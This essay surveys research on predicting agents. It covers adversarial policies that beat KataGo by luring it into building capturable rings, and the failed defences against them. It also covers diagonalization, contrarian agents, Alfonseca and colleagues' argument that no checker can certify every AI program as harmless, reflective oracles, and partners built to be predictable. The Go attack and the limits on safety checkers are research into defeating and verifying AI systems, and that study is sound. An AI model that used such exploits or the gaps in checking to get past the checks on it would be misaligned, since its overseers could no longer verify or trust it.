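Researchers have built a player that uses its opponent's own network. KataGo is a freely available Go program that is much stronger than any human. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one in July 2026, but he had a two-stone head start, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网 (*受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*, 2026).

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, which they called an adversary, to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the numbers inside it. Like KataGo, it chose its moves by tree search. On KataGo's turns, the search ran KataGo's policy network and drew a move from the probabilities it produced. In training, the adversary played against fixed versions of KataGo and learned only from its own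 moves, so it learned to beat KataGo without learning to play like it.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

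They trained a second adversary against this protected version, using about 14% of the computation that had gone into training KataGo. It leads KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's own forecast typically gives it a better than 99% chance of winning for most of the game, often until just before the capture. The second adversary also beat KataGo without the protection against early passing, even when KataGo searched far longer than it needs to in order to beat the best humans:

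| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used only 600 simulations per move and was a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it. The team also let the public play it on a Go server for a month. After more than 2,300 games, it ranked about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It may have been at a disadvantage against people because it predicted their moves with KataGo's network. Wang and colleagues doubted that better predictions would have helped much, since the adversary did badly even against some other versions of KataGo.

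This is consistent with the copying argument. The adversary could have played the moves that KataGo's network rated most likely, which would have made it about as strong as one of Europe's hundred best players, the level Wang and colleagues estimated for KataGo without search. Instead, it used the network only to predict replies. Its own competence depends on which opponents it is measured against, since it plays excellently against KataGo but very poorly against ordinary players.

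The adversary's predictions were also inexact. They came from KataGo's policy network without its search, so the adversary sometimes predicted that KataGo would miss a threat that KataGo's search would find. The researchers tried a version that also ran KataGo's search at every KataGo turn in the adversary's own search. This multiplies the computation by the number of simulations KataGo uses. Even then the copy can predict the wrong move, because KataGo's search is partly random.

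A partial copy of the search still helped. Wang and colleagues took five positions in which the adversary had thrown away a winning game against KataGo running a million simulations per move. When the adversary used 10 simulations to predict each of KataGo's replies, it found the right move in two of the five positions. It did so in three with 100 simulations, in four with 10,000 and in all five with 100,000.

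The adversary did much worse without a copy of its opponent. Still using KataGo's network to predict replies, it won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. But people could use the same strategy without any copy. A strong Go player on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The player even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. The player didn't need to know KataGo's exact moves, only that it would probably fail to rescue the ring in time.

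### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023 the adversary had lost all 50 of its games against a new version that used only 32 simulations per move. But after further training against the new versions, the adversary won 47% of its games against one that used 4,096 simulations per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was KataGo's own extra training, which had continued since 2022. For the second, they trained an adversary and a defender in turn for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go program with a transformer, the kind of network that most language models use, in case the fault lay in the older design, which processes the board in small patches. The table shows how adversaries did after training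 against each defended program. The 27% figure is from *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of the work.

| Defence | Program's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Extra training, to December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Extra training, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

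All the adversaries in the table used some form of the ring strategy. Another adversary won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version with 512 simulations per move, by getting KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, a new adversary trained without access to the earlier ones won 81% of its games when the defender used 512 simulations per move, but only 4% when it used 4,096. KataGo switched to transformers in August 2026, but Tseng and colleagues' results suggest that a change of design alone won't remove the weakness.

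In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explained why fixes for one attack don't carry over to the next. Rings differ in size, in how firmly their stones connect and in what lies inside them, and these features combine in a vast number of ways. Such rings rarely come up when KataGo plays itself, so it has little chance to learn to handle them. Each adversary finds one or two variations that work and keeps using them. People can easily defend against these variations, so the adversary can beat KataGo and still lose to a beginner.

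## A machine that does the opposite of what is predicted

The adversary that beat KataGo ran KataGo's network to find out what its opponent would do. A contrarian agent runs its predictor's program to get the prediction, and then does something else. No predictor, however capable, can correctly predict such an agent.

Suppose the agent has a lever that it can push left or right. The predictor is a program, *P*, that reads a description of any agent and answers "left" or "right". The agent, *C*, has two instructions:

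1. Run *P* on a description of *C*.
2. If the answer is "left", push the lever right. If it is "right", push the lever left.

*C* does the opposite of whatever *P* predicts, so any answer *P* gives is wrong. If *P* never answers, *C* never moves, and *P* has predicted nothing. *C* has to contain a complete description of itself. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that such programs exist, and programmers have written short ones.

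The proof that Turing's halting problem can't be solved works the same way. A solution would be a program that can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose someone had such a program, *H*. They could then write a second program that runs *H* on its own code, stops if *H* predicts it will run forever, and runs forever if *H* predicts it will stop. *H* would be wrong about this second program, so *H* can't exist. The proof of the time hierarchy theorem uses the same trick, called diagonalization.

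*C* needs no skill. Most of it is a copy of *P*, and it doesn't need the copy if it receives the prediction as input. An inverter, one of the simplest parts of a computer chip, outputs "off" when it receives "on" and "on" when it receives "off". If a superhuman predictor has to feed its forecast of the inverter's output into the inverter, the forecast will always be wrong.

The copying argument doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the predictor is right. The inverter also isn't smarter than anyone, whereas Yampolskiy argues that people can't predict a superintelligence because it is smarter than they are. Other people can easily predict the inverter. A bystander who hears the forecast "on" can be sure the output will be "off", as long as nobody feeds the bystander's forecast into the inverter too.

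### Scriven's contrarian people

The philosopher Scriven (1965) argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* that people can also do the opposite of what is predicted. He started with forecasts that fail because people learn of them. For example, an insurer turns down a driver with a terrible record. Although the insurer never announced a forecast, the driver infers that it expects another crash, takes more care and doesn't have one.

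Forecasters usually try to avoid this by keeping their forecasts secret. Scriven's proof is about an agent who can work out the forecast anyway. The agent has at least two options and cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which option to take. The agent also has all the predictor's information, and has time to work out what follows from it before choosing. Suppose this information implies that the agent will choose a particular option. The agent works this out and chooses another, so some of the information must have been false. Therefore, if all the information is true, it can't imply which option the agent will choose.

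A predictor that knew everything about such a contrarian agent would therefore make no prediction rather than a wrong one. Scriven concluded that events can follow exact laws without being predictable, even in principle. After the agent had made its choice, a psychologist might still explain it exactly. The argument also covers computers, and Scriven thought it would be simple to program one to be contrarian.

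Scriven proposed a test of whether a person could defy a forecast based on complete knowledge of them. Someone guesses aloud whether Scriven will turn his head left or right, and he turns it the other way. An all-knowing psychologist might have announced the opposite of the guess, and perhaps Scriven could not have defied that. But each guess has an even chance of matching the psychologist's forecast, so after ten defied guesses, there is only a 1 in 1,024 chance that none matched.

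Choosing at random would also foil a predictor, but less reliably. With *n* equally likely options, a guess is right 1/*n* of the time, whereas a contrarian who knows the prediction never matches it. The difference is 50 percentage points with two options and only 5 with twenty.

Even a contrarian agent can't defy every predictor. If it must go left or right, and one person predicts left while another predicts right, one of them will be correct. Scriven noted that an agent can defy at most one fewer predictor than it has options. Many agents also have no wish to defy anyone. In Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a predictor who rewards people based on the choice it foresaw, people can benefit from being predictable.

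A forecast of what a large group will do can sometimes be right even after it is published. Suppose a candidate's share of the vote will be 70% minus a fifth of the share pollsters publish, because confident supporters stay at home. If the pollsters publish 60%, the candidate gets 58%. If they publish 58.3%, the candidate gets 58.3%, and the forecast is right. The economist Herbert Simon showed that there is always a correct forecast like this when the vote changes smoothly with the published figure.

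Scriven replied that the vote may not change smoothly. Suppose 52% of voters support a candidate, but 5% of all voters will desert if a published forecast puts the candidate above 50%. The candidate then gets 47% if the forecast is above 50% and 52% if it isn't, so no published forecast can be right. The inverter is an extreme case of this, because it has only two outputs and always switches to the one the predictor didn't name.

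### Who has time to finish

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson found a gap in the argument. Scriven had given the agent enough time to work out the prediction, but the predictor also needs enough time to make it. Each has to follow the other's reasoning to the end, and Scriven tacitly assumed that both could finish. Lewis and Richardson called this assumption the Compatibility Premise and saw no reason to accept it.

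Two programs, a predictor and an agent, illustrate the difficulty. Each has a fixed budget of steps and tries to simulate the other. A simulation takes one step for each step of the simulated program, plus ten to start up and respond. The predictor names the move the agent makes in its simulation, or guesses "left" if it runs out of steps. The agent does the opposite of what the predictor names in its simulation, or pushes left if it runs out.

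| Predictor's budget | Agent's budget | What happens | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,200 | The predictor runs out and guesses "left". The agent sees this at step 1,010 and pushes right. | Wrong |
| 1,500 | 1,200 | The agent runs out and pushes left. The predictor sees this at step 1,210 and says "left". | Right |
| 1,205 | 1,200 | Both run out. The predictor guesses "left" and the agent pushes left. | Right by luck |

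The predictor and the agent can each simulate the other to the end only with a budget at least ten steps larger than the other's, so they can't both do it. In practice, a program usually takes several steps to simulate one step of another, which widens the range of budgets at which neither can finish.

Given more computing power, such as 1,500 steps, the predictor can therefore predict the machine, just as someone with a fast enough copy of Deep Blue can predict Deep Blue's moves. Neither program in the example is intelligent, and the outcome depends on which one has more steps.

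A predictor can also succeed by hiding its prediction from the agent. Suppose the agent has 1,200 steps and the predictor only 1,000, but the agent has an out-of-date version of the predictor's program. That version answers "left" after 300 steps, so the agent pushes right at step 310. The real predictor knows which version the agent has, so it can follow the agent's whole calculation in 320 steps and correctly predict "right". Scriven allowed for this exception, in which the agent wrongly believes it knows everything the predictor knows. But a predictor that acts on such an advantage may reveal it, so Scriven advised saving the advantage for when a lot is at stake.

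Lewis and Richardson argued that the predictor gains nothing by reversing its prediction, as people often suggest it should, if the agent can finish working out the predictor's final prediction. However many times the predictor reverses itself, the agent will defy the prediction it settles on.

Lewis and Richardson accepted that for every predictor there is a possible agent that would defeat it. But for every agent there is also a possible predictor that would get it right. Scriven needed a single agent that could defeat every possible predictor, and the existence of such an agent doesn't follow. Similarly, for every number there is a larger one, but no number is larger than all the others.

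Giving the agent unlimited time would not help Scriven, because the predictor could have unlimited time too. If either finished, the other could follow its calculation to the end and finish as well, but they cannot both finish without the Compatibility Premise. Both would therefore calculate forever, and the agent would never push the lever. Our original agent *C* would get stuck the same way if *P* tried to predict it by running it.

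People who try to predict their own choices face both problems. Rucker (2011), in *The World is Unpredictable*, argues that someone who knew what they were going to do could deliberately do something else, and that their mental simulation of themselves would produce results more slowly than they do. In the example with budgets, a program would need at least ten more steps than it has.

### How complex a predictor has to be

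Lewis and Richardson's predictor can succeed with more time. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg asked what a predictor could do with unlimited time. His predictors read the beginning of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and try to predict the next digit. A predictor *learns* a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

For every predictor that always gives an answer, there is a contrarian sequence of 0s and 1s in which it gets every digit wrong. The first digit is the opposite of its first prediction, the second is the opposite of its prediction given the first, and so on. For example, if a predictor starts by predicting 0 and then always predicts that the previous digit will repeat, its contrarian sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, a pattern a child would soon see.

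A predictor can't avoid this problem by guessing at random. Each digit of the sequence can be the one the predictor is less likely to name, so the predictor does no better than chance.

Legg measured the complexity of a sequence or a predictor by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The predictor's program plus a few instructions for flipping its answers is enough to produce the contrarian sequence. If the predictor takes 5,000 bits and the extra instructions take 100, the sequence has a complexity of at most 5,100 bits. A 5,000-bit predictor therefore can't learn every sequence with a complexity of up to 5,100 bits.

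More generally, suppose a predictor can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to *n* bits. It can't learn its contrarian sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity of more than *n*. But the sequence's complexity is at most the predictor's plus a constant, *c*, for the extra instructions, so the predictor's complexity must be more than *n* − *c*. Legg also showed that some predictors only slightly more complex than this can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*.

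A simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. If a sequence starts with a million random bits and continues with zeros forever, a predictor that always predicts 0 will be wrong about half a million times and then never again. But learning *every* sequence up to a given complexity requires a complex predictor, and so does learning some individual sequences. Legg proved that for any *n*, there is a sequence with a complexity of roughly *n* bits that no predictor much simpler than that can learn.

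Those sequences are so slow to compute that nobody could produce much of one. If some program can produce the *n*th digit of a sequence in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, a single short predictor can learn it. After seeing *n* digits, the predictor runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. It then picks one that has produced the right digits so far and copies its next digit. A short program can therefore replace a complex one, but only with an impractical amount of computation. Predicting the 51st digit this way would take about 5 × 10³⁰ steps.

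Complexity in this sense does not measure competence. A short program can play perfect chess if it has time to follow every line to the end of the game, and a very long program may contain only a list of random moves. Legg's theorem therefore shows that a predictor for all agents would have to be complex, but it does not show that a strong player is harder to predict than a weak one.

### Can anyone check whether a program is dangerous?

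In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a 2016 preprint published in a journal in 2021, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied Turing's result to AI safety. They considered a checker that would read any program and its input and decide whether running the program would harm people.

The proof that no such checker can exist builds a new program around an arbitrary program *T*. The new program runs *T* sealed off from the world, then does something harmful if *T* ever stops. It is therefore harmful if and only if *T* stops, so a checker that was always right about harm could solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

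The proof is correct, but it rules out only a checker that gives the right answer for *every* program. A program might, for example, search for whole numbers that would disprove Fermat's last theorem and launch a missile if it finds any. For centuries, nobody could be certain that this program was harmless. Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem in the 1990s showed that it is, even though no general method exists for answering such questions.

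A useful checker also doesn't have to settle every case. It could approve a program only when it found a proof that the program was safe, and refuse all the others. It would refuse some harmless programs, perhaps including many useful ones, but wouldn't approve a harmful one if the definition of harm was right. Turing's theorem doesn't rule out such a checker. Nor does it rule out checking a program that has to stop after a billion steps, because someone could in principle run the program in isolation until it stopped and see whether it did anything harmful.

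Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledged that people can verify some programs, such as those for train scheduling, but argued that these methods work only for highly restricted programs and inputs. A superintelligence would be written in a general-purpose language and would take the state of the world as its input. That is a good reason to expect verification to be hard, perhaps too hard. But the theorem doesn't show this about any particular AI, since many programs in general-purpose languages are easy to check.

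They also pointed to busy beavers, tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. In 2016, mathematicians still didn't know whether about 40 of the machines with five internal states would ever stop. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every remaining case and confirmed the 1989 record, held by a machine that runs for 47,176,870 steps. Each of the hard cases needed its own proof. The example supports the view that small programs can be very hard to predict, but it also shows that people can sometimes predict them.

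Yampolskiy quotes two of the paper's researchers, Rahwan and Cebrian, as saying that Turing and the logician Alonzo Church proved that we can't ensure certain properties of an algorithm without running it. Running a program isn't always enough either, because one that has run for a year without stopping might stop tomorrow. But we don't always need to run a program to know that it will stop, as with one whose only instruction is to print "hello".

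### When both sides are predicting

In matching pennies, two players each secretly choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Each player therefore wants to predict the other without being predicted.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) explains why two programs playing matching pennies can't both predict each other perfectly, even if each has the other's source code and unlimited computing power. Suppose the first program, which wants to match, will choose heads. The second, which wants to differ, predicts this and chooses tails. The first predicts that and also chooses tails, which contradicts the assumption that it would choose heads. The same happens if we start with tails. If each program tries to predict the other by running it, neither ever finishes.

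Game theory's solution is for both players to choose at random. Suppose each round is worth 1 to the winner and −1 to the loser, and the second player chooses heads with probability *q*. The first player can then expect

*q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1

from choosing heads, and 1 − 2*q* from choosing tails. If *q* is 0.6, always choosing heads wins 60% of the rounds and gains 0.2 a round on average. Only when *q* is ½ does the first player have nothing to gain from either choice. The same reasoning applies to the second player, so the only stable arrangement is for both to choose each side half the time. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

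If a player chooses between two moves at random with equal odds, any predictor, however good, will be right half the time. But a player who always chooses this way can't take advantage of an opponent's predictable habits, and most people have some.

In the 1930s the psychologist Louis Goodfellow asked people to invent a sequence of five heads or tails. Poundstone reports in *You Don't Need ESP to Predict Behavior* that 78% of them started with heads. Goodfellow also studied the guesses of radio listeners in a supposed test of telepathy. If we call each listener's first choice H, the most popular patterns included HHTHT, and almost nobody chose the same side five times. People avoid long runs because they don't look random, although a fair coin is as likely to produce HHHHH as any other sequence of five.

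### Two machines at Bell Labs

In the 1950s two researchers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, built machines to exploit such habits. David Hagelbarger built the first, SEER. The summary of his paper, *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*, suggests that telephone companies could use computers that adapt to customers' changing needs. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, then built a simpler version with about half as many relays, the electrical switches that served as its memory.

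*On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) describes how both machines worked. Hagelbarger's SEER distinguished eight situations, according to whether it had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether it had repeated or changed its choice between them. For each situation it kept a count, from −3 to 3, of whether repeating or changing would have won more often. If following this count had won on both of the last two occasions in that situation, SEER followed it again. If it had won on only one, SEER followed the count three times out of four, and if it had lost on both, SEER chose at random.

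Shannon's machine used the same eight situations, seen from the opponent's side. For each one, it stored only whether the opponent had repeated or changed their choice the last two times. If the opponent had repeated both times or changed both times, the machine predicted they would do so again. Otherwise it chose at random.

Breazu and colleagues report that both machines usually beat people. To find out which was better, the Bell Labs researchers built a third machine to umpire and had the two play several thousand games against each other. Shannon's won by about 55 to 45. When Breazu and colleagues rebuilt both in software, Shannon's won all ten of their 200-round games, by an average of 112.8 to 87.2. A modern program that searches the opponent's whole history for repeated patterns beat Shannon's machine by almost the same margin.

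These machines could only play matching pennies, yet they beat people who had designed telephone networks. This is consistent with Vinge's Principle, because the people were less competent than the machines at this game. They couldn't stop themselves from falling into patterns. The machines' predictions were also far from exact, but a predictor that is right only 55% of the time still wins comfortably over a few hundred rounds.

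Someone who knows how Shannon's machine works can beat it with a good memory and no insight into anybody's mind. The player keeps the same record as the machine, which is the last two entries for each of eight situations, or sixteen entries in all. When the two entries for a situation agree, the machine predicts a third like them, so the player does the opposite and is certain to win. The last two entries now differ, so the next time that situation comes up, the machine chooses at random and the player has an even chance. If the player repeats their latest entry in that round, the last two agree again, and the next win in that situation is certain. The player therefore wins 75% of the rounds in the long run.

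No predictor, however elaborate, has an advantage against random play. Satat's *Mind Reader*, a student project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, combined 26 predictors, some of them based on Hagelbarger's and Shannon's rules, and gave more weight to whichever were doing best. Against a computer that chose at random, its error rate after 997 rounds was 50%.

### Rational players who can't learn to predict each other

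Matching pennies has a simple equilibrium because both players know exactly what each result is worth to the other. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), the statistician Dean Foster and the economist Peyton Young describe games in which players don't have this knowledge. Even perfectly rational players of these games can't learn to predict each other, even approximately, whatever method of learning they use.

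Suppose matching on heads is worth 1.1 to the first player instead of 1. The second player would have to choose heads 48.8% of the time, rather than 50%, to leave the first player with no reason to prefer either side. But the second player doesn't know about the extra 0.1, so they can't work out this figure. A rational player also has a reason to choose at random only if both options seem *exactly* equally good. When the payoffs could be any numbers in some range, a player's prediction will almost never make the two options seem equally good, so the player will usually have a definite best choice.

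An opponent who learned to predict those definite choices would exploit them. The first player would notice and change, which would make the opponent's predictions wrong again. Foster and Young proved that in such games the players' forecasts remain substantially wrong for a positive fraction of the time. The players don't need to be contrarian, since each is only trying to get the best result. The theorem is about learning from observed play, and it doesn't rule out prediction by someone who knows both players' payoffs and methods.

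### Prediction that allows for randomness

Fallenstein and colleagues asked how programs could reason about each other without getting stuck. Their answer uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. A program can query the oracle on whether another program's probability of outputting 1, rather than 0, is above a given number. The oracle returns yes if the probability is higher and no if it is lower. If the two are equal, the oracle may answer at random.

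This lets the oracle handle a program that does the opposite of what is predicted. Suppose the program asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability *r*, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *r*. If 1 − *r* were above ½, the oracle would have to answer yes every time, so the program would never output 1. If it were below ½, the oracle would have to answer no every time, so the program would always output 1. Both cases are contradictions, so *r* must be ½. The oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, and the program outputs 1 half the time.

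The program still does the opposite of what the oracle tells it. But the oracle answers questions about the program's probabilities, and when a probability is exactly ½, the oracle may give either answer. Anyone else who asks the same question gets a separate random answer, so the program can't find out what the oracle has told them. They can predict the program's probabilities but not its next output. As in the election with a smooth response, some forecast remains true even after the agent reacts to it.

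An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions without running the other agents' programs. Suppose every outcome has a value between 0 and 1. The agent describes a program that gives out 1 with probability

(value of action 1 − value of action 0 + 1) / 2,

and asks the oracle whether this is above ½. If action 1 is worth 0.7 and action 0 is worth 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle says yes and the agent takes action 1. If the actions are equally good, the probability is ½ and the oracle may choose for it at random.

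Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents who all choose in this way play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. In matching pennies, both agents choose heads half the time, so each guesses wrong on half the rounds even though it knows the other's probabilities perfectly.

No ordinary program can do everything a reflective oracle does. But for a limited set of questions that refer only to each other, Fallenstein and colleagues showed how to find suitable answers by solving for the equilibrium of a specially constructed game.

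Later work let the agents learn about each other as they played. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles to define a set of strategies that includes the best responses to the other strategies in it, so agents can assign some probability to the strategies their opponents actually use. Agents that occasionally pick one of their theories at random and act on it for a while come close to playing a Nash equilibrium, even if they start without knowing the rules of the game. They avoid Foster and Young's result partly by not always taking the action that looks best. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor extended this approach in 2025, including to agents that predict their own future choices instead of planning them. A computer can approximate the oracles these agents need ever more closely, but in general it can't tell how close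 its approximation is.

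## A chess engine that makes itself predictable to a weaker partner

An agent working with a weaker partner may want to be easy to follow, unlike a contrarian agent, which tries to defeat its predictor. A strong chess player who shares a side with a beginner gains little from starting a brilliant attack if the beginner won't know how to continue it. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) presents chess engines built for this situation.

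The experiments used two team formats. In *stochastic tag team*, each side has a strong engine and a weak one, and a coin toss before every move decides which of them makes it. The partners can't consult each other. In *hand and brain*, a format that people also play, the strong engine (the brain) names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak one (the hand) chooses a move with a piece of that type. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he plays as the brain, he often picks worse moves because they suit his partner better.

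In the main tests, the weak player on both teams was the Maia network that imitates people rated 1100. The opposing team's strong player was Leela, searching 1,500 positions per move, which gave it a rating of about 3050. Hamade and colleagues built three engines to compete with it:

- The *tree* engine runs a tree search with Maia's own network and makes no use of Leela.
- The *expector* engine considers five promising moves. For each one, it works through all four ways the next two coin tosses could fall, simulates the players' replies, and picks the move with the best average chance of winning, as judged by a short Leela search.
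- The *attuned* engine is Leela's network after further training on games between teams of Leela and Maia.

The table shows each engine's score in tag team, where an equal partner would score 50%, and its score playing alone against Leela in ordinary chess.

| Strong partner | Tag team, against Leela's team | Alone, against Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Expector | 66.5% | 14.0% |
| Tree | 56.5% | 0.5% |
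| Attuned | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| Maia | 7.5% | 0% |

All three engines were far weaker than Leela but made better partners. In hand and brain they scored between 55% and 60%, and the tree engine did best. A team of two Maias lost badly (last row), so being weak and similar to the partner isn't enough to make an engine a good partner.

The expector's own moves reduced its team's chance of winning by 1.37 percentage points on average, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But its Maia partner lost only 3.37 points per move, while Leela's partner lost 4.21. Much of this difference came from setting traps for the other team's Maia. A version of the expector that only set traps scored 62.5%, and one that only helped its partner scored 57.0%.

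In these games only the strong engine predicts its partner. Maia, the weak one, just plays the position. But hand and brain shows how often Maia would guess right if it used its own move as its prediction, as Yudkowsky's amateur does with Kasparov. Maia would have played the brain's move 44% of the time when the brain was Leela, 52% when it was the attuned engine and 60% when it was the tree engine, so the better partners were also easier for Maia to predict. Complete agreement was worse, though. Maia playing alone, which is like having a brain that always agrees with the hand, scored 40% against Leela's team.

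An engine that suits one weak partner may not suit another. The expector built for Maia scored only 44% when its partner was a weakened Stockfish about as strong as Maia. It did better with imitations of 23 individual people, modeling each one with the general Maia network closest to that person's rating. Its median score was 53.3%, and it clearly beat Leela's team with 18 of the 23.

### What it costs to be foreseen

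The *price of predictability* is the best result any policy can reach, minus the best result among policies the predictor can foresee. Let *J*(π) be the average result of a policy π when nobody reacts to predictions of it, and let *F* be the set of policies the predictor can foresee exactly with the time and information it has. Then

price = max *J*(π) over all policies − max *J*(π) over the policies in *F*.

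Restricting the choice to policies in *F* can't improve on the best unrestricted policy, because every policy in *F* is also available without the restriction. In tic-tac-toe, the restriction makes no difference if the predictor is a careful adult and the goal is never to lose.

Suppose a task consists of ten separate decisions, each worth up to 10 points. At seven of them, the predictor can foresee the best option. At the other three it can't, and the best options it can foresee are worth 9, 7 and 4 points. The best policy scores 100 and the best policy the predictor can foresee scores 90, so being predictable lowers the score by 10 points.

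If the agent follows the foreseeable policy, the predictor can make the same ten decisions and also score 90. A predictor that can foresee an agent's every move can therefore do as well as the agent by copying it.

The exception is when the partner's foresight itself improves the result. For example, two people carrying a sofa downstairs do better if each knows when the other is about to turn. Suppose that correctly predicting a decision lets the partner prepare, which adds a bonus to the team's score, and that wrong predictions do no harm.

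| Policy | Decisions foreseen | No bonus | Bonus of 2 | Bonus of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best option every time | 7 | 100 | 114 | 128 |
| Gives up 1 point to be foreseen once more | 8 | 99 | 115 | 131 |
| Gives up 1 and 3 points | 9 | 96 | 114 | 132 |
| Foreseeable every time | 10 | 90 | 110 | 130 |

The agent does best by being predictable wherever the bonus is larger than the points it gives up. With a bonus of 4, being predictable at every decision scores higher than always choosing the best option, but the agent does better still by being unpredictable at the one decision where predictability would lose it 6 points. The predictor can't earn this bonus just by copying the agent, because it would have no partner preparing for its decisions.

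The bonus can also be negative. If other drivers know that a self-driving car will always give way, they can keep pulling out in front of it.

### Playing more like people

An engine can make itself predictable to people by playing as they do. Networks that predict human moves already play this way, but the ones that imitate strong players are weaker than the players themselves. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) added a search that stays close to such a network's suggestions.

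Let τ(*a*) be the probability that the human-imitating network gives to move *a*, and *Q*(*a*) the search's forecast of the result. The search chooses its own probabilities π(*a*) to maximize

Σ π(*a*) *Q*(*a*) − λ Σ π(*a*) log [π(*a*)/τ(*a*)].

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they become more different. The number λ sets the size of the penalty for a difference. If the forecasts are fixed, the best π(*a*) is proportional to τ(*a*) × e^(*Q*(*a*)/λ).

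For example, suppose people choose one move 80% of the time and another 20%, and the search forecasts 0.50 for the first and 0.60 for the second. With λ = 1, the program plays the second, better move 22% of the time, hardly more than people do. With λ = 0.1, it plays that move 40% of the time, and with λ = 0.02, 97%.

Jacob and colleagues used this formula for the board game Diplomacy. In chess and Go, an ordinary tree search guided by a network that imitates human play has a similar effect. The constant *k* in AlphaGo Zero's search formula controls how closely the search follows the network.

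A short search of 50 simulations made the chess and Go programs both stronger and more humanlike. The Maia network for players rated 1900 matched 54.3% of their moves with search, up from 53.2% without it. In Go, the match rate with professionals rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. With well-chosen settings, the programs also won more than 85% of games against the same networks without search. People plan ahead, so a program that plans a little imitates them better. When the chess search was freer to depart from the network's predictions, its match rate fell to 52.4%.

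These programs did no worse than pure imitation. But that comparison doesn't measure how much strength a program loses by being predictable, because the best possible policy would be far stronger than a human-imitating network with a short search.

Diplomacy offers better evidence that being human-like can make a program stronger. Seven players compete for territory, often by cooperating, and all reveal their orders at once. The experiments used a version without negotiation. With λ at 0.1, the program predicted people's orders as well as the imitating network did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ at 0.001, it scored about 5% more than a search with no penalty and also predicted people better.

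When eight different programs played in randomly mixed groups, the one with λ at 0.001 averaged 32.9% of the points, against 31.3% for the next best, a search without the penalty. Each figure has a standard error of 0.7 points, so this lead could be chance. But a gain would make sense in Diplomacy, because a player's result depends on how well its orders fit with those of several others, and some of the other programs imitated people.

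### Reasoning that a weaker model can continue

The tag-team idea also works with language models. In *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) had a stronger model and a weaker one write solutions to school mathematics problems together. A coin toss after each word decided which model would write the next. Training then made the stronger model more likely to write as it had in the solutions that reached the right answer.

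Before training, 99% of the stronger model's answers contained calculations in a special notation that the weaker model didn't use. After 20 rounds of training, none did. The stronger model's accuracy when working alone fell from 39% to 33%, still above the weaker model's 24%. The training method may have caused this drop, rather than the change that made the model easier to follow, since training the model on its own with the same simple method eventually led to a similar drop.

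*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used a better training method and harder competition problems. The weaker partner was a frozen copy of the stronger model, made before training. When the two models worked together, they took turns writing whole steps of the solution. Each score in the table is the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts.

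| Training | Score alone | Score with weaker partner | Overlap with partner's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 55.6% | 52.4% | 95.7% |
| In tandem | 54.9% | 54.7% | 97.2% |

The overlap is the same measure as the acceptance rate in speculative decoding. The model trained in tandem was easier for its partner to predict, and its score barely dropped when the partner wrote half the steps. When it worked alone, its score was 0.7 points lower, but the standard errors are about 2 points, so the difference may be noise.

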